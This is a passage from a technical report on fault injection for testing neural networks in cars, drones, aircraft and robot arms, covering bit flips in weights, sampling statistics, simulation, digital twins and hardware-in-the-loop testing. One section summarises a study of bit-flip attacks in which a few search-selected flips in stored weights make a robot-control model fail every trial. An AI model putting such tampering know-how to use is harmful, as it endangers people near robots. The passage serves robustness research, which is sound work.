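For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the mantissa bits are all zero. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes *E* to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight to 0.50000006, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026) shows that a single mantissa flip never changes a value by more than half its size, whereas an exponent flip can multiply it by 2¹²⁸.

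The result also depends on the original value. A number between 2 and 4, such as 3, has a 1 in the highest exponent bit, so the flip turns it into practically zero. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 there, and most trained weights are well below 2, so flipping this bit in a weight nearly always makes the weight enormous.

Even then, the network may mask the fault. The giant weight is multiplied by an activation, and many activations are exactly zero because a common type of layer replaces negative results with zero. If the activation is not zero, the product is far larger than everything else in the sum. Further multiplication can overflow to infinity and then to "not a number", a special code for undefined results. Any "less than" comparison with that code is false, so a rule such as "brake if the distance is below 20 metres" would not trigger.

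How bad the worst flip can be depends on the number format:

| Format | 0.5 after its highest exponent bit flips | 0.5 after its lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| Half precision (16 bits, 5 of them exponent) | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer in steps of 0.01 | −0.78 (highest bit; no exponent) | 0.51 |

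In the last row, the memory holds the whole number 50 and the software multiplies it by a *scale* of 0.01. Flipping any single bit of the stored number changes the weight by at most 1.28.

Ko and colleagues injected random bit flips into Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, in bfloat16 format. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits had little effect until about one in 100,000 of those bits was wrong. When they flipped the highest exponent bit at an average of only 0.15 flips per trial, accuracy still fell to the level of guessing in one trial in 100. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) also found the highest exponent bit to be by far the most vulnerable, in networks that generate video. Ko and colleagues also report that language models lose accuracy at bit error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50, an older image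 classifier, does. Part of that gap is probably due to size, since a network with far more bits gets far more flips at the same rate.

Range clipping limits the damage in any format. Engineers record the largest and smallest activations in fault-free runs, and the software replaces anything beyond them with the nearest limit. If a layer normally produces values from 0 to 6, clipping reduces a value of 10³⁷ to 6. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead sets such values to zero, with a circuit that adds 0.08% to the area of its accelerator chip design. The replacement values are still wrong, but later layers can handle numbers of that size. Neither method catches a weight that changes from 0.5 to 0.75, and *CREATE* reports that errors within the normal range still did harm.

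Engineers should inject faults into the network in the number format and with the protection it will have on board, because they can learn little about an 8-bit version with clipping from a campaign on the 32-bit version.

### A battery estimator with stuck bits

In the 2025 electric-vehicle study introduced earlier, Skoglund and colleagues injected faults into the inputs of a network that estimates how full a battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway. The network is an LSTM, a type designed for sequences, which takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and outputs a charge percentage. The team used a trained network and public recordings of a lithium-ion cell.

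The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit floating-point number. For each run, the team forced one bit of one input to 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from intact data. They left out the sign bit and the highest exponent bit because the resulting numbers could have crashed the program. That made sense for a study of the network, but in a car the crash would matter too. The remaining 62 bits, across three inputs and two stuck values, gave 372 faults, few enough to test them all.

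Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. Exponent bits mattered far more than mantissa bits. When a high exponent bit is stuck at 0, the reading drops to practically zero. The effect of a bit stuck at 1 depends on the reading:

- Bit 11 stuck at 1 turns a scaled reading of 0.4 into 1.6 but leaves 0.6 unchanged.
- Bit 12 stuck at 1 turns 0.6 into 1.2 but leaves 0.4 unchanged.

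The temperature stayed near the top of its range, so only bit 12 affected it. The voltage fell below 0.5 as the battery emptied, and bit 11 began to affect it at about 44% charge. A test using only a nearly full battery would have recorded the fault in bit 11 as harmless.

The size of an input error did not reliably predict the size of the output error. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature readings changed most, yet the estimates changed least. Skoglund and colleagues attribute this to how the network weights its inputs, which is hard to predict from outside.

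They conclude that the network needs a *safety cage*, a simple monitor without AI that blocks the network's output when the estimate leaves a safe range. The strictest safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers can check by conventional means. The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, and the team leaves evaluating the monitor to future work. The monitor also uses voltage and temperature. If a bit sticks before the signal branches, the monitor and the network receive the same wrong voltage, so the monitor would need its own sensor or another way to check the reading.

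Another weakness is that both error measures the team used ignore the sign of the error. The dangerous estimates are those that are too low, but one that is 20 points too low counts the same as one that is 20 points too high.

### How many faults to try

Trying every fault is impractical for larger networks. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights, about the size of ResNet-50, has 800 million possible single-bit faults. If a run on one picture takes 10 milliseconds, testing every fault on 1,000 pictures would take about 250 years.

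Engineers therefore draw faults at random. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a paper on integrated circuits, pointed out that researchers often did this without saying how far the results could be trusted, and showed how to calculate the number of injections needed. The usual formula is

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) / (*t*²*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the acceptable margin of error and *p* the expected share of harmful faults. The constant *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. As *p* is unknown beforehand, engineers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

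With *N* = 800 million and *e* = 0.01, the formula gives 9,604 injections, which would take about 27 hours for the same 1,000 pictures. The size of the network hardly affects this number, since a network with a hundredth of the weights would still need 9,593 injections. But reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point raises the number to about 959,000.

*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) tested this kind of sampling on a network built into a programmable chip. About 16,000 injections, chosen for a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence, gave trustworthy results without running all 1.9 million, but a sample with a five-point margin did not.

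The sample estimates the share of faults that are harmful, and a small share of 800 million can still be a lot of faults. If 1,000 of the flips are catastrophic, a random sample of 9,604 has a 98.8% chance of containing none of them. Even if no injection in the sample does any harm, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*, or 0.03%, which is about 250,000 faults.

One remedy is to divide the fault space into groups and sample each separately. A one-point margin for every bit position in the network above would require about 307,000 injections. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also groups faults by the value they corrupt, because the same flip can turn one number into 10³⁸ and another into zero. Before running the network, it calculates how much each flip would change each range of values. It then concentrates the injections on common ranges where a flip's effect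 is hard to predict, and weights the results by how often each range occurs.

On ResNet8, a very small image classifier, Bires and colleagues could compare TreeFI's estimates with an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million activation faults. TreeFI stayed within one percentage point of the true rates with 34,934 injections in 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. No such reference is available for larger networks, and TreeFI is still designed to estimate a rate. It injects few faults into ranges with risk scores near zero, so it could easily miss a rare dangerous fault there. Bires and colleagues also flip only one bit at a time and acknowledge that real hardware faults can corrupt several.

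Random fault injection can miss the bit flips that do the most damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested bit flips in networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of them, OpenVLA, has about 7 billion weights, stored in this test as 8-bit integers. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it succeeded in 88% of trials without faults and in 80% with 300 random flips, a difference within normal variation. With three flips selected by a search program, it failed all 50 trials. Networks that build up each movement in several steps withstood more selected flips, but 100 to 300 were enough to eliminate most or all of their successes. On a real arm, a network of this type put a block into a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, in 16 with 100 random flips and in none with 100 selected flips.

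The random result is the better guide to accidental faults, because radiation strikes bits at random. The selected flips matter if someone may tamper with the memory. They also show that small integer weights do not make a network safe, since all of them stayed within the bounds of the format. The test covered only flips in the stored integers, but a flip in a scale, which is usually a floating-point number, could change many weights at once.

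### From a wrong output to a hazard

Most of these campaigns count an injection as harmful if it changes the network's answer. This is a crude test for a car. It would count a fault as harmful if the network labelled a lorry as a van, even though the car still brakes. A check of labels alone would also miss a fault that leaves the label correct but adds 10 metres to the estimated distance, making the car brake too late.

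Even a plainly wrong output may have no consequences. In the earlier example of the braking car, one missed frame adds only 2 metres to the stopping distance, but seven in a row cause a collision. The percentage of wrong frames alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so engineers should replay whole sequences in order and record how long the errors last.

Small errors can also add up. A drone without satellite navigation may estimate its position by summing its movement between successive camera frames. At 30 frames a second, an error of 1 centimetre per frame puts the drone 18 metres off after a minute if the errors all point the same way. If they point forwards and backwards at random, the typical error is only about 40 centimetres. Measuring the average size of the error per frame would not distinguish these two cases.

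Gao and colleagues attribute their result with OpenVLA to what they call modest errors, which built up over about 200 steps. The three selected flips changed each movement by 0.105 on average, but the network's normal movements measure only 0.169 on the same scale, so the average error was more than half the size of a typical movement. Accumulation may well have contributed, but errors that large could ruin a grasp without it.

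Xie and colleagues found evidence that an AI system can correct for some faults in later steps. They injected errors into a software agent that plays Minecraft, in which a language model plans the task and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each action. The agent's success rate collapsed when about two in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner, whereas the controller tolerated error rates up to about one in 10,000. One reason is that the controller runs at every step and can make up for a bad action, while a bad plan misdirects many steps. The planner also has unusually large activations that make it more sensitive to errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correction. In a second experiment, on the controller alone, errors while the agent was looking for trees only changed its route, but errors while it was chopping one down could make the task fail.

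Some faults have little visible effect when a network is tested on recorded data. An engineer can replay a misaligned image to the network, but if a command comes 0.3 seconds late during a replay, the recorded car does not move any closer to the obstacle. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine vision-language-action models in simulation with misplaced cameras, wrong calibration and timing faults, one kind at a time. Without faults, all nine succeeded in 93 to 98% of trials. For the eight tested on every set of tasks, success fell to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Training for visual robustness did not help against calibration and timing faults.

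## Injecting faults in a simulation or digital twin

A simulated drive can react to a late brake command, unlike a recorded one, and the simulated car can crash thousands of times without damage. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of a road junction on a single laptop. How far such results apply to a real car depends on the simulated sensors and physics, which engineers have to build and check separately.

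### One run in closed loop

For the braking car with a frozen camera, a run repeats the following steps, perhaps 100 times per simulated second.

1. The simulator works out where everything is and, whenever a camera frame is due, renders the image.
2. The injector sits between the simulated camera and the driving software. Before the fault starts, it passes on each new frame. During the fault, it passes on the last good frame again.
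3. The software processes the frame as it would on the road and issues throttle, brake and steering commands.
4. The simulator applies the commands to its model of the car and advances time by one step.
5. The oracle checks the simulator's own record of positions against the safety rule.

The run ends when the car stops, hits something or runs out of time.

The earlier equations treated a freeze as a simple delay, but with real software in the loop, a freeze can also corrupt the software's estimates of speed. Many driving programs contain a tracker, which estimates an obstacle's speed from the change in its position between frames. Suppose the car is travelling at 13.9 m/s and the image freezes for 1 second when the obstacle is 30 metres away. The obstacle appears to stay 30 metres ahead, so the tracker estimates that it is moving forward at the same 13.9 m/s. When fresh frames return, the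 measured distance drops from 30 to 16 metres within a tenth of a second, which implies a closing speed of about 140 m/s. A filter designed to discard impossible readings may then reject the correct distance. If the filter needs three consistent frames to accept it, the car travels another 4 metres before braking, which uses up the 4 metres it had to spare in the first calculation.

An engineer could add a tracker to the block diagram, but only after realising that it mattered. Running the actual software removes the need to guess which components matter.

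The injector can also delete the obstacle from the network's output, hold the brake command at zero or weaken the simulated brakes. Injecting faults into the image exercises all the software but requires realistic images. Injecting them into the list of obstacles requires no images, so the simulation runs faster, but it bypasses the network.

### What makes a simulation a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine, such as a specific car with half-worn brake pads. Data from that machine keep the simulation up to date, and someone has measured how closely the two agree. A generic simulation of a car model, with brake values from the manufacturer's brochure, meets none of these conditions.

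Many papers use the term "digital twin" more loosely, and two of them apply it to what this report defines as simulations. *EAST* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) defines digital twins as virtual representations that maintain state correspondence with a physical system, but runs its tests in a robot simulator that receives no data from a physical robot. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (Wei, Hu et al., 2026) uses the term for a simulation of a Cessna 172P. The simulation represents the aircraft type rather than an individual aircraft, and it uses approximate formulas for the engine sensors. The paper leaves calibration with real flight-recorder data to future work.

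A common measure of how well a twin tracks its counterpart is the root-mean-square error. The engineer gives both the same commands, records a quantity such as position at *N* moments, and calculates

RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ)² ],

where *y*ₖ is the measured value and *ŷ*ₖ the twin's value at moment *k*. Zero means perfect agreement, and the result has the same unit as the quantity, here metres.

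A twin's reported error means little unless one knows how long the twin ran without correction. Suppose the twin's brakes are too strong by 0.3 m/s². If the engineer resets the twin to the car's measured position and speed every 0.1 seconds, the position error never exceeds 1.5 millimetres. If the twin runs freely for 3 seconds of braking, the error grows to 1.35 metres and the RMSE over the run is about 0.6 metres. The free-running error is the relevant one for fault injection, because there is no real car with the same fault to provide measurements for correcting the twin. For a braking car, the error at the end matters more than the average. An error of 1.35 metres is too large to determine whether a 0.6-second freeze is safe, because the calculated margin in that case was only 0.7 metres.

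Wei and colleagues report an RMSE, but it measures a neural network's error against their simulator, and the network predicts only a fiftieth of a second ahead when in use. Their check of the simulator against reality is qualitative. The simulated readings rise and fall in the patterns described in the literature on engine faults. This is useful evidence that the formulas have the right signs, but it does not show that a temperature rises by the right amount or at the right speed.

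### Overwriting a signal or damaging the part

The simplest way to inject an engine fault is to add an offset to a sensor reading, for instance 20 degrees to the oil temperature. In a real engine with a failing oil cooler, the oil pressure would also drop, because hot oil is thinner. Offsetting only the temperature gives the simulated engine hot oil at normal pressure, which a real cooler fault would be unlikely to produce.

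Wei and colleagues damage the simulated part instead. Their injector works in three layers:

- Each fault has a physical state, such as the length of a crack or the amount of oil lost, which evolves over time. Some faults grow steadily, some worsen quickly and then level off, and others appear suddenly once a threshold is passed.
- The fault state can reduce engine power, which a flight simulator called JSBSim turns into changes in speed and altitude.
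- The fault state also changes intermediate quantities such as cooling efficiency, compression and friction. Formulas convert these into 23 readings, including the temperatures of the four cylinders.

In the cooler example, the injector lowers only the cooler's efficiency, and the formulas then calculate a higher temperature and a lower pressure. The simulation covers 19 faults in this way. A crack in a baffle, a metal sheet that directs cooling air, heats one cylinder and barely affects the oil. Complete engine failure changes nearly everything, and the aircraft loses altitude.

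The offset is still the right method when the temperature sensor is broken and the cooler is fine, because only the temperature reading should then be wrong. The engineer has to decide which part has failed and inject the fault there. For the braking car, a speed reading that is 10% too low represents a sensor fault, while a flat tyre would change the speed reading, the car's direction and its grip together.

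Simulating damage to a part takes more work, and the result depends on the chain of effects someone has specified. One of the 19 faults is a rough-running engine, which a pilot would probably notice first as vibration. Vibration is not among the 23 readings, so that symptom is missing however carefully the fault's progression is modelled.

Wei and colleagues used the simulation to produce training data for a network that diagnoses faults. For each faulty flight, they simulated a golden run with the same starting conditions and random numbers but no fault, then calculated the difference between the two flights at every time step. The difference is exactly zero before the fault starts. Afterwards, the autopilot reacts to the loss of power and the flights diverge for reasons only indirectly related to the engine, so the team used only the first 120 seconds after injection.

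The diagnostic network scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed faults and wrong diagnoses, compared with 0.91 when it received only the raw readings. With the differences alone, it scored 0.99. The network would probably score lower on a real aircraft. The paired flights share the same random sensor noise, so the subtraction removes it completely, which is impossible with a real sensor because its noise is unknown. The test flights also came from the same simulator as the training data, so an error in the simulator's formulas would affect both and leave the score unchanged.

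### Choosing which faults to simulate

A closed-loop run with complete driving software is slow, and simulating every fault on DriveFI's list would have taken Jha and colleagues 615 days, so they used a faster calculation to choose which faults to simulate in full.

The calculation relies on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose links carry probabilities. In DriveFI, the variables are the signals in the driving loop at successive moments, such as obstacle positions, raw commands and smoothed commands. The links follow the structure of the software, and the probabilities come from recorded runs. To assess a fault, the program sets the affected variable to its faulty value and leaves everything upstream unchanged, because a corrupted brake command does not alter the image that came before it. It then works out the most likely commands that follow, predicts the car's motion with simple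 equations and calculates the safety margin. The fault goes on the list if it turns a positive margin into a predicted margin of zero or less. A fault is more likely to qualify when the margin is already small, so the method also selects dangerous moments.

DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas weeks of random injection had found none. The four hours presumably cover only selecting the faults, since simulating all 561 one after another, at nine minutes each, would take three and a half days.

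The comparison with random injection shows that targeted selection can find hazards that a large random campaign missed, but it does not measure how much of the gain comes from the Bayesian network. If 561 of the 98,400 listed faults are critical, 5,000 faults drawn uniformly at random from the list should include about 28 of them, and the chance of drawing none is below one in a billion. So the 5,000 random injections probably came from a different and milder set of faults, or many of the 561 are less dangerous than predicted.

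DriveFI also does not establish how many dangerous faults its selection rejected. Engineers can estimate this by simulating a random sample of the rejected faults. If 300 simulations, which take about 45 hours in total, produce no hazard, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the rejected faults, or nearly 1,000, are dangerous.

### Injecting wrong perceptions, whatever their cause

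A car can fail to detect another vehicle because of mud on the lens, an overloaded graphics chip or a gap in the training data. Nascimento and colleagues inject perception errors, which they call hallucinations, directly between perception and control instead of simulating their causes. The same test therefore works for a car with cameras, lidar or both.

The simulated car has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars have right of way. The controller predicts when each of them will reach the junction, picks a gap and adjusts the car's speed so that it arrives in the middle of that gap. The loop contains no neural network. The perceived positions come from the simulator, with some sensor error added in every run, including the fault-free ones. Six kinds of hallucination then alter these positions.

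| Hallucination | What the controller receives | Odds of a collision relative to fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One of the crossing cars is absent | 5.2 |
| Blind region | All cars within a wedge of 40° to 60° are absent | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | Positions are about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 |
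| Linear drift | All distances are multiplied by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.5 (could be chance) |

Even so, collisions were rare, occurring in a little over 1% of the fault-free runs and about 4% of the runs with the injector switched on. Many runs with the injector on contained no hallucination, because the injector activated it only with a set probability between 1% and 50%. At 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision were not measurably different from those in fault-free runs, but at 50% they were 8.5 times as high.

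The ranking in the table depends strongly on the junction. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a measurable effect. When the missing or phantom car was third in line, the odds were a quarter of those without a fault. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no measurable difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that different starting positions or speeds would probably change these results. Linear drift had far fewer runs than angular drift, so its effect is less certain and it may not be the mildest of the six.

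The injector also brought the car closer to other traffic, reducing the average minimum distance from 8.6 metres to 7.0. The hallucinations alone cannot explain this. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start decided whether the hallucination would be present for the whole run. Averaged over the five probabilities, it was present in about 18% of these runs, yet the average minimum distance across all of them fell by 1.73 metres. If the other 82% behaved like fault-free runs, the affected runs would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the fault-free average of 8.6 metres. The injection code may have slowed the control loop, much as Moradi's fault blocks used processor time on the embedded board, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the faults were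 active.

The collision results are more convincing, because collisions increase with the probability of a hallucination and disappear when it is low. However, a run could also end with the car waiting at the junction forever. The analysis counts only collisions and distances, so it would rate a car that sees phantoms and never crosses as perfectly safe.

Injecting missed cars directly, instead of the faults that cause them, has the same weakness as the error models in block diagrams, because it does not show how often a given fault would make a particular network miss a car. The timing of the errors is also simplified. In the intermittent runs, the injector made a new random draw in each control cycle, about 70 times a second, so a missing car kept reappearing within milliseconds and the misses did not cluster as a real network's do.

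### EAST: faults in simulated robot arms

A control run with the injector on but set to change nothing would have helped explain the unexpected difference in distance. Tian and colleagues included 1,600 such runs in their study of robot arms. Their framework, EAST (Embodied AI Safety Testing), also assesses whether the robot completed its task separately from whether it did so safely, which many robot tests combine.

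The simulated robot has two arms and performs six tasks: handing a block from one arm to the other, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle. Two learned controllers, known as policies, separately controlled the robot in each task. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) receives images from three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. RDT (Robotics Diffusion Transformer) also receives a written instruction.

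EAST has eight *fault operators*, each making one type of change. In a first experiment, Tian and colleagues ran each operator 200 times.

| Fault operator | Runs that broke a safety rule, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Hide the target object in the image | 85 |
| Delete the target from the instruction | 67 |
| Swap two roles in the instruction | 67 |
| Move or turn an object | 68 |
| Change the friction of an object | 68 |
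| Override a gripper command | 76 |
| Delay the commands to one arm | 68 |
| Mistime the release during a handover | 200 |

Under the distinction drawn at the start, moving an object changes the robot's surroundings and is not a fault in the machine. EAST counts it as a fault because published reports of unsafe robots describe such situations. Its operators come from a review of 15 papers, in which the team found 81 usable descriptions of safety problems.

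The eight operators, six tasks and two policies give 74 admissible combinations. The two instruction faults apply only to RDT, because ACT takes no instruction, and they work in all six tasks (12 combinations). The handover fault applies to both policies, but only in the one task that includes a handover (2 combinations). The other five operators apply to both policies in all six tasks (60 combinations).

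For each run, EAST checks the logs to confirm that the fault took effect, and discards the run as invalid if it did not. It then checks whether the robot met the hazard that the fault was meant to create. A mistimed release, for example, creates no hazard if the robot drops the block before the handover. In the first experiment, all 1,600 faults took effect, but the robot met the intended hazard in only 1,230 runs. It broke a safety rule in 699 of those and coped with the hazard in the other 531. In the 370 runs where it did not meet the hazard, it failed at the task without breaking a rule.

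The main experiment gave each method of choosing faults 600 tests, divided into five repetitions.

| Method | Valid runs | Runs that broke a safety rule | Task completed despite a violation | Combinations with a valid run, per repetition | Distinct patterns of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 82 | 63 of 74 | 27 |
| Random choice among permitted faults | 546 | 197 | 93 | 53 to 59 of 74 | 39 |
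| First applicable rule | 600 | 248 | 106 | 12 of 74 | 8 |

EAST attempted all 74 combinations in every repetition and obtained valid runs for 63. In the pooled records, every invalid run involved the gripper override, so the 11 missing combinations probably all involved it too. Each repetition had 120 tests, which allowed only one or two runs per combination.

EAST was no better than random choice at finding dangerous behaviour. Random choice led to slightly more violations and considerably more distinct patterns of failure, but it missed between 11 and 15 of the combinations in a repetition. A team that must show it tested every kind of fault on every task would therefore prefer EAST, while one that wants to find as many different failures as possible could draw permitted faults at random. The permission checks matter more than the choice between these two methods. Drawing faults without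 any checks produced a valid test in only 416 of 600 attempts.

### What the 82 unsafe successes show

In 82 of EAST's 515 valid runs (16%), the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. A test that checked only task completion would have passed all 82. The same pattern appeared with both other methods. These results support the argument for a separate safety oracle.

It is harder to tell how many of the violations the faults caused. EAST classifies a run as a safety failure only if the robot met the hazard that the test was meant to create. A fault-free run has no such hazard, so it cannot count as a safety failure however roughly the robot handles the object. All 600 fault-free runs therefore scored zero, as did 600 runs in which the simulator randomised the scene without any of EAST's faults. The 1,600 control runs also scored zero, probably for the same reason. They show that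 EAST does not attribute safety failures to faults that had no effect, but they do not show that the robot is safe without faults.

The results by operator also raise doubts. Violations occurred in 67 or 68 of 200 runs for each of five very different faults, from a deleted word to a delayed arm. Five unrelated faults are unlikely to be equally dangerous. A simpler explanation is that these policies break certain rules in about a third of runs even without a fault. Applying the same safety rules to the fault-free runs, without requiring a hazard, would show whether they do.

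One of the 82 cases, which Tian and colleagues describe in detail, fits this explanation. The fault changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container", but the robot still put the container on the plate. The safety rule it broke requires a released object to lie within 5 centimetres of its target horizontally and 3 centimetres vertically. The log records the violation at position 1 and the completed task at position 121. If position 1 is the start of the run, the robot had hardly had time to pick anything up, and the container's starting place may have triggered the rule, rather than a bad release.

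The handover fault is more convincing. All 200 runs with it broke a rule, a far higher rate than for any other fault, and letting go of a block before the other hand is ready would clearly be unsafe.

Tian and colleagues did not compare any result with a physical robot. They say that contact forces, motion, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure could differ on real hardware, and they leave the comparison to future work. Their safety rules cover only what the simulator records, and the study includes one robot design, six tasks and two policies. EAST shows how to organise a fault-injection campaign and document every run, but the failure rates it reports are for the simulated robot.

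### Physics and images that the simulator gets wrong

A simulated fault can have only the effects that the simulator's physics allows. EAST changes friction by overriding a number, but a real gripper pad can be greasy on one side, deform under load or leave residue on the object. A real robot with a worn pad may drop a cup because the cup slowly rotates in its grip. If the simulated contact does not permit rotation, the simulated robot will keep holding the cup.

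Injected faults make such gaps more important because they push a machine into unusual situations. A car simulator may model tyres accurately for normal driving, where they hardly slip. If a fault makes the car detect an obstacle late, it brakes and swerves at the limit of its grip, where simple tyre equations are least reliable. A simulator that matches reality well in fault-free runs may therefore be inaccurate in faulty ones.

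A network trained on real photographs may perform differently on rendered images, which often have cleaner surfaces, simpler reflections and less sensor noise. If it detects fewer obstacles in rendered images, a mild blur may be enough to cause a simulated crash that would not occur on the road. If the rendered scene is easier, for example because a car stands out sharply against a plain background, the network may still detect the car under a blur that would make it miss the car in real traffic. Because simulation can overstate or understate the effect of a fault, engineers cannot simply add a safety factor. They can partly check for this error by photographing a real scene, rendering the same scene, applying the same fault to both and comparing how much the network's detections deteriorate.

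The policies in EAST came pretrained with the simulator, so rendered images were presumably familiar to them. Unfamiliar images would therefore be a problem on the physical robot instead of in the simulation. Nascimento and colleagues avoid images altogether, so they cannot test a network.

### Runs that cannot be repeated

A simulation gives the same result every time only if engineers control every source of variation, including the random numbers, the order in which parallel tasks finish and the timing of messages between programs. In a typical setup, the simulator and the driving software are separate programs that run at the same time. If the computer is briefly busy, the software may process a frame one cycle late. At 20 m/s and ten frames a second, the car then starts braking 2 metres later, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

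In the junction study, the traffic simulator and the controller exchange data over a network connection, and one control cycle took 14.5 milliseconds on average. The latency fault is defined as 20 or 40 cycles, so its length in seconds varies with the load on the laptop. EAST likewise measures an arm's delay in calls to the policy. Anyone reproducing either fault on a real machine first has to convert the delay into seconds.

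One remedy is to make the simulator wait for the software at every step. This makes runs much easier to repeat, but software that is too slow for the road will always appear to finish on time. The alternative is to let both run without waiting for each other and repeat each test. Suppose three of ten runs with a fault end in a collision, and none of ten runs without it do. If the fault had no effect, three collisions spread by chance over the 20 runs would all fall among the faulty ones about one time in ten. Ten repetitions are therefore too few here to attribute the collisions to the fault with confidence.

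Tian and colleagues repeated all 1,600 faulty runs of their first experiment with the same random numbers, and every repeat produced the same safety-relevant events, though the movements could differ in detail. They also repeated eight selected cases from the main experiment ten times each with different random numbers for the policy, and all 80 runs matched in the same sense. These 80 matches are weaker evidence than they seem because five of the eight cases used ACT, which normally gives the same output for the same input, so changing its random numbers may have changed very little.

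### A twin that has only seen healthy operation

Engineers usually fit a digital twin to data from normal operation, because that is nearly all the data they have. Once a fault occurs, the twin has to predict behaviour it was not fitted to.

Suppose a month of ordinary driving shows that a car decelerates at 1 m/s² with the brake pedal pressed 10% of the way and at 4 m/s² with it pressed 40%. A twin that extrapolates linearly from these data predicts 10 m/s² under full braking, which would stop the car from 20 m/s in 20 metres. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4.5 m/s², the real car needs 44 metres. The twin may have tracked the car almost perfectly all month, so its RMSE would not reveal this error. An injected camera freeze makes the car brake late and hard, in the range where the twin is wrong.

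The aircraft simulation includes a component of this type. Subtracting a fault-free flight requires a complete second simulation, so Wei and colleagues also trained a neural network on healthy flights to predict the normal readings. This made diagnosis about four times as fast and lowered the F1 score only from 0.961 to 0.955. Poor predictions after a fault don't harm diagnosis, because the gap between prediction and reading reveals the fault. However, the network would be a poor place to inject a fault, because its training data don't show how a damaged engine behaves.

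Slow faults are difficult even for diagnosis. The network bases each prediction on the latest readings, so if a fault raises the temperature very gradually, the prediction can rise with it and the gap between prediction and reading stays small. The team therefore trained the network to predict ten steps ahead instead of one, which improved the score from 0.945 to 0.955. Faults with the weakest signs were still the hardest to identify, above all an engine that only needs maintenance.

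Engineers can extend the range of conditions a twin covers by running tests, such as full braking on a wet track, or use physical equations to limit what the fitted part can predict. For every faulty run, they should record whether speeds, forces and temperatures stayed within the range of the data used to build or check the twin. A simulated collision at a deceleration outside that range is a reason to test further, but it doesn't yet show how the real car would behave.

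Most simulations also run the driving software on a powerful workstation. If the workstation processes a frame in 20 milliseconds and the car's computer needs 150, the simulated car brakes on more recent information than the real one would have, and a fault that would overload the car's computer may have no effect in the simulation.

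## Running the real onboard computer against a simulated world

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the onboard computer is real, and everything it senses and controls is simulated. For the braking car, a workstation simulates the road, the cameras and the brakes. The computer intended for the car runs the driving software and sends its commands to the workstation. If the network takes 150 milliseconds to process a frame on that computer, the test includes the same delay.

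Some problems appear only on the real computer. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a software framework for drones, connects a simulator to small robot computers called NVIDIA Jetson modules, so engineers can check whether the networks fit in graphics memory and whether the processor slows down when it gets hot. Jha and colleagues ran Baidu's driving software on a workstation with two large graphics cards, where such limits would be much less likely to show.

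In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026) say that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 recommends hardware-in-the-loop testing. They connected an engine controller to a simulated petrol car and altered the signals between them. Their injector offers nine types of fault, including drift and lost packets, and they also injected 15 combinations of simultaneous faults. The controller ran on a prototyping computer instead of the production unit. This is common, but it means the timing results may not apply to the computer used in the car.

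### Where the simulated signals enter

Engineers have to decide where simulated values replace those from the real sensors. The test leaves out everything between the sensor and that point.

PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, has a mode that runs its normal flight software on the real flight controller. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* says this tests most of the flight code. However, MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture* explains that in this mode the autopilot doesn't start any onboard sensors and disables the actuators. A bug in the code that reads the gyroscope would therefore go unnoticed.

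The frozen camera has the same problem. A bug in the camera software causes the freeze, and that software never runs if the simulated images enter after it. As in a block diagram, engineers can then only imitate a freeze they already know about.

Abboush and his co-authors inject faults into messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. The controller receives and decodes these messages as it would in a car, but the setup omits the sensors' own electronics. *LGSVL Simulator* (2020) can supply driving software with raw camera images and laser scans, or with a finished list of obstacles for testing the planner alone.

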